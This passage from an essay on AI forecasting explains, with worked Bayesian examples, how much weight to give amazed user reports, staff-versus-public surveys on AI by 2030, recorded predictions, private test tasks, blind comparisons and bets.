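For a user chosen in advance, amazement would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and would raise a forecast from 30% to 81%. But a forecaster who finds ten amazed posts online hasn't chosen anyone in advance. About 1,000 people will have written such posts if the claim is true and about 100 if it is false, so ten will be easy to find either way. Finding them has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, and the forecast should stay at 30%.

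The total number of posts would be very informative, but a reader sees only what a feed happens to show and rarely knows how many people tried the system. Failures reach the public in the same way, so a collection of ridiculous mistakes by a chatbot with a million users is equally weak evidence of how often it makes them.

One way round the problem is to follow people who write about every important model, whether or not it impresses them. Simon Willison announced no turning point on the day Claude Opus 4.5 came out, so his later enthusiasm is more informative than a post by a stranger who has never written about a disappointing model. Readers still have to consider how often he is enthusiastic.

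### Counting the same progress twice

A forecaster who follows benchmarks already knows much of what an astonished user is reacting to, because the better model caused both the high score and the astonishment. How far the user's report should move the forecast therefore depends on how much more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, given the score.

Suppose a model's score alone has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a forecast from 30% to 56%, and a user's report alone has a ratio of 2. Suppose also that users of any model with such a score would be astonished 66% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Once the score is known, the report has a ratio of only 1.1 and should raise the forecast from 56% to 59%. Multiplying the original ratios would give 6 and a forecast of 72%, which is too high.

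A reported change of mind should move a well-informed forecaster when it describes something the model's scores don't already imply, such as much better performance on untidy work than its results on tidy tasks would suggest. If users are less impressed than the scores would predict, the forecast should fall.

Daniel Kokotajlo's update in early 2026 is hard to weigh because it drew on both METR's measurements and his own impression of Claude Opus 4.6. His impression was new evidence if the model seemed better than he expected from a system with its measured time horizon. But if he was only impressed by how good it was, he counted some of the same progress twice. Nobody else can tell which happened, and he might find it hard to tell himself.

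### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

If people disagreed about AI's future mainly because some had seen more impressive outputs than others, they should also disagree about what AI can do now. Anthropic tested something close to this in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

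*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026) describes two polls about AI progress. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults, and Anthropic ran an internal poll that 1,334 employees answered. Both groups saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, and said when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert. The groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but their forecasts differed widely.

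A forecaster can't learn much about 2030 just by asking people how good AI is today, because two people can agree on that and still disagree about how fast it will improve. The Axios column *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) draws a similar contrast when it calls the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory".

The staff have different experiences to draw on. Among staff, 59% said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Sacher and colleagues found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally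 strong in each. The groups seem to differ in their experience of what AI can do rather than in their theories of the labour market, which is how the survey's researchers interpret the result.

Staff have watched their own work change quickly, which is useful evidence about the pace of progress, but people judge this kind of evidence badly. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, which implied median GDP growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed most to this gap, and METR's developers misjudged their own time savings in early 2025 even though they had just done the work.

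The views of the 1,334 employees are far from independent. The employees all work for the same company, which sells AI, and they share its tools and internal discussions. People who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to apply for a job there. If the errors of any two employees have a correlation of 0.8, the whole group provides about as much evidence as 1.25 independent people.

The gap between 39% and 91% may also overstate the disagreement, because these figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If everyone in one group thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was 45% likely and everyone in the other thought it was 55% likely, 0% of the first group and 100% of the second could say they expect it. The public could also answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis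 excluded those answers. The public's expectations may also be changing. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question.

Benjamin Todd's comparison found that the public had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, which is a reason to take the staff's view seriously but doesn't show that they are right about 2030. A forecaster might reasonably treat their 91% as one strong report from people who know the technology well and have a stake in it.

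### Making a report more informative

The most useful thing people can do to help others learn from their reactions to an AI system is to write down a prediction before trying it, because nobody can then misremember it. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* shows how recorded predictions make it possible to correct later ones. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but a year later only 14% reported a reduction. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected one over the following year. If reductions fall short of expectations by the same proportion, about 17% will report one. This correction is crude, especially if different people answered each year.

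METR wants to use the same idea for productivity. On one survey question, its participants put the value gain from AI at 2x for March 2026 and forecast 2.5x for March 2027. METR hopes to survey them again and compare their new answers with the forecast. The comparison would show whether people can predict their own later impressions, though those impressions could still be wrong.

A private set of test tasks helps because one striking output is a very small sample. Suppose you keep 20 tasks from your own work that have never been online, and choose them before the next model comes out. You expect a model that is good enough for the job to solve 70% of them, and one that isn't to solve 40%. If the new model solves 14, the likelihood ratio is

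(0.7/0.4)¹⁴ × (0.3/0.6)⁶ ≈ 39

That raises a forecast from 30% to 94%. If the model solves 11 tasks, the ratio is about 0.9 and the forecast barely changes, however brilliant some of the 11 answers were. The calculation assumes that, once you know how good the model is, knowing whether it solved one task doesn't help you predict whether it will solve another. If the tasks closely resemble each other, 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 independent tasks would.

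The First Proof test in early 2026 used ten unpublished lemmas in much this way, and the results surprised Daniel Litt. Henry Yuen's private test was a single question about quantum games. He reacted strongly to the result, but one question couldn't show how often a model would succeed on similar ones.

Comparing models blind guards against a different error, which is letting a model's reputation affect the user's judgment of it. A colleague can remove the names and shuffle the answers. Altmeyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kloft and colleagues in which people did better at a task when they wrongly believed that an AI system was helping them, even when the researchers described the AI negatively. The experiment measured people's performance, not their opinions of a model, so it supports blind testing only indirectly. But if belief in an AI system can improve someone's work when there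 is no system, a user who knows which answers came from the famous new model will struggle to judge it fairly.

VandeHei runs most of the AI's medical suggestions past his doctor, who he says agrees "almost every time". This agreement would be better evidence if the doctor wrote down a recommendation before seeing the AI's, and if VandeHei counted the disagreements.

Leaving out failures can reverse the meaning of a report. Suppose a strong model solves a certain kind of problem on 20% of attempts and a weak one on 2%. A success on the only attempt favours the strong model by a likelihood ratio of 10. If a user made 50 attempts and says only that the model succeeded, the ratio falls to about 1.6, because even the weak model would probably succeed at least once. If the user says that it succeeded exactly once in 50 attempts, the evidence favours the weak model by about 2,000 to 1. Learning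 how many problems OpenAI had posed also changed the meaning of its October results, though much less.

A report is easier to correct when it gives numbers for something that others could count. VandeHei writes that AI is "smarter than 95% of the people on 95% of topics", but he lists neither the people nor the topics. METR's participants gave numbers for a defined quantity, but their answers differed noticeably between two questions that were phrased differently and should have had equivalent answers. Asking for the same number in more than one way is an easy check on how precisely to interpret it.

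A bet adds a cost for being wrong and requires people to agree on terms. Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu had odds, a deadline and a judge, which most published opinions lack. But a sincere bettor can still be wrong, and money doesn't remove bias. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment.

Answers about hypothetical stakes are weaker evidence still. The median participant in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, and some offered more than METR's estimate of their whole pay. METR suggests that a future survey actually take away some respondents' access for a month. This would test how much respondents value the tools, but that value includes how pleasant the tools are to use, so it wouldn't measure productivity.

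People usually find a report more convincing if it goes against the writer's interest or earlier position, and Bayes' rule partly supports this. If an enthusiast would be amazed 95% of the time when a claim is true and 90% when it is false, their amazement raises a forecast of 30% only to 31%. If a sceptic would be amazed 10% of the time when it is true and 2% when it is false, their amazement raises the same forecast to 68%. Andrej Karpathy's reversal on coding agents was useful partly because he had said publicly, only three months earlier, that agents didn't work. VandeHei's complaint about business gains is more informative than his praise because it goes against the main message of his article.

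It is easy to give too much extra weight to a sceptic's change of mind. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs, people who had almost ruled something out changed their views a lot in response to weak evidence. Also, among thousands of sceptics, a few will change their minds after any new release, and those few will attract the most attention. A forecaster can avoid this selection effect by naming five sceptics before the next model comes out and then finding out what all five think of it, including any who tried it and saw no reason to write about it.
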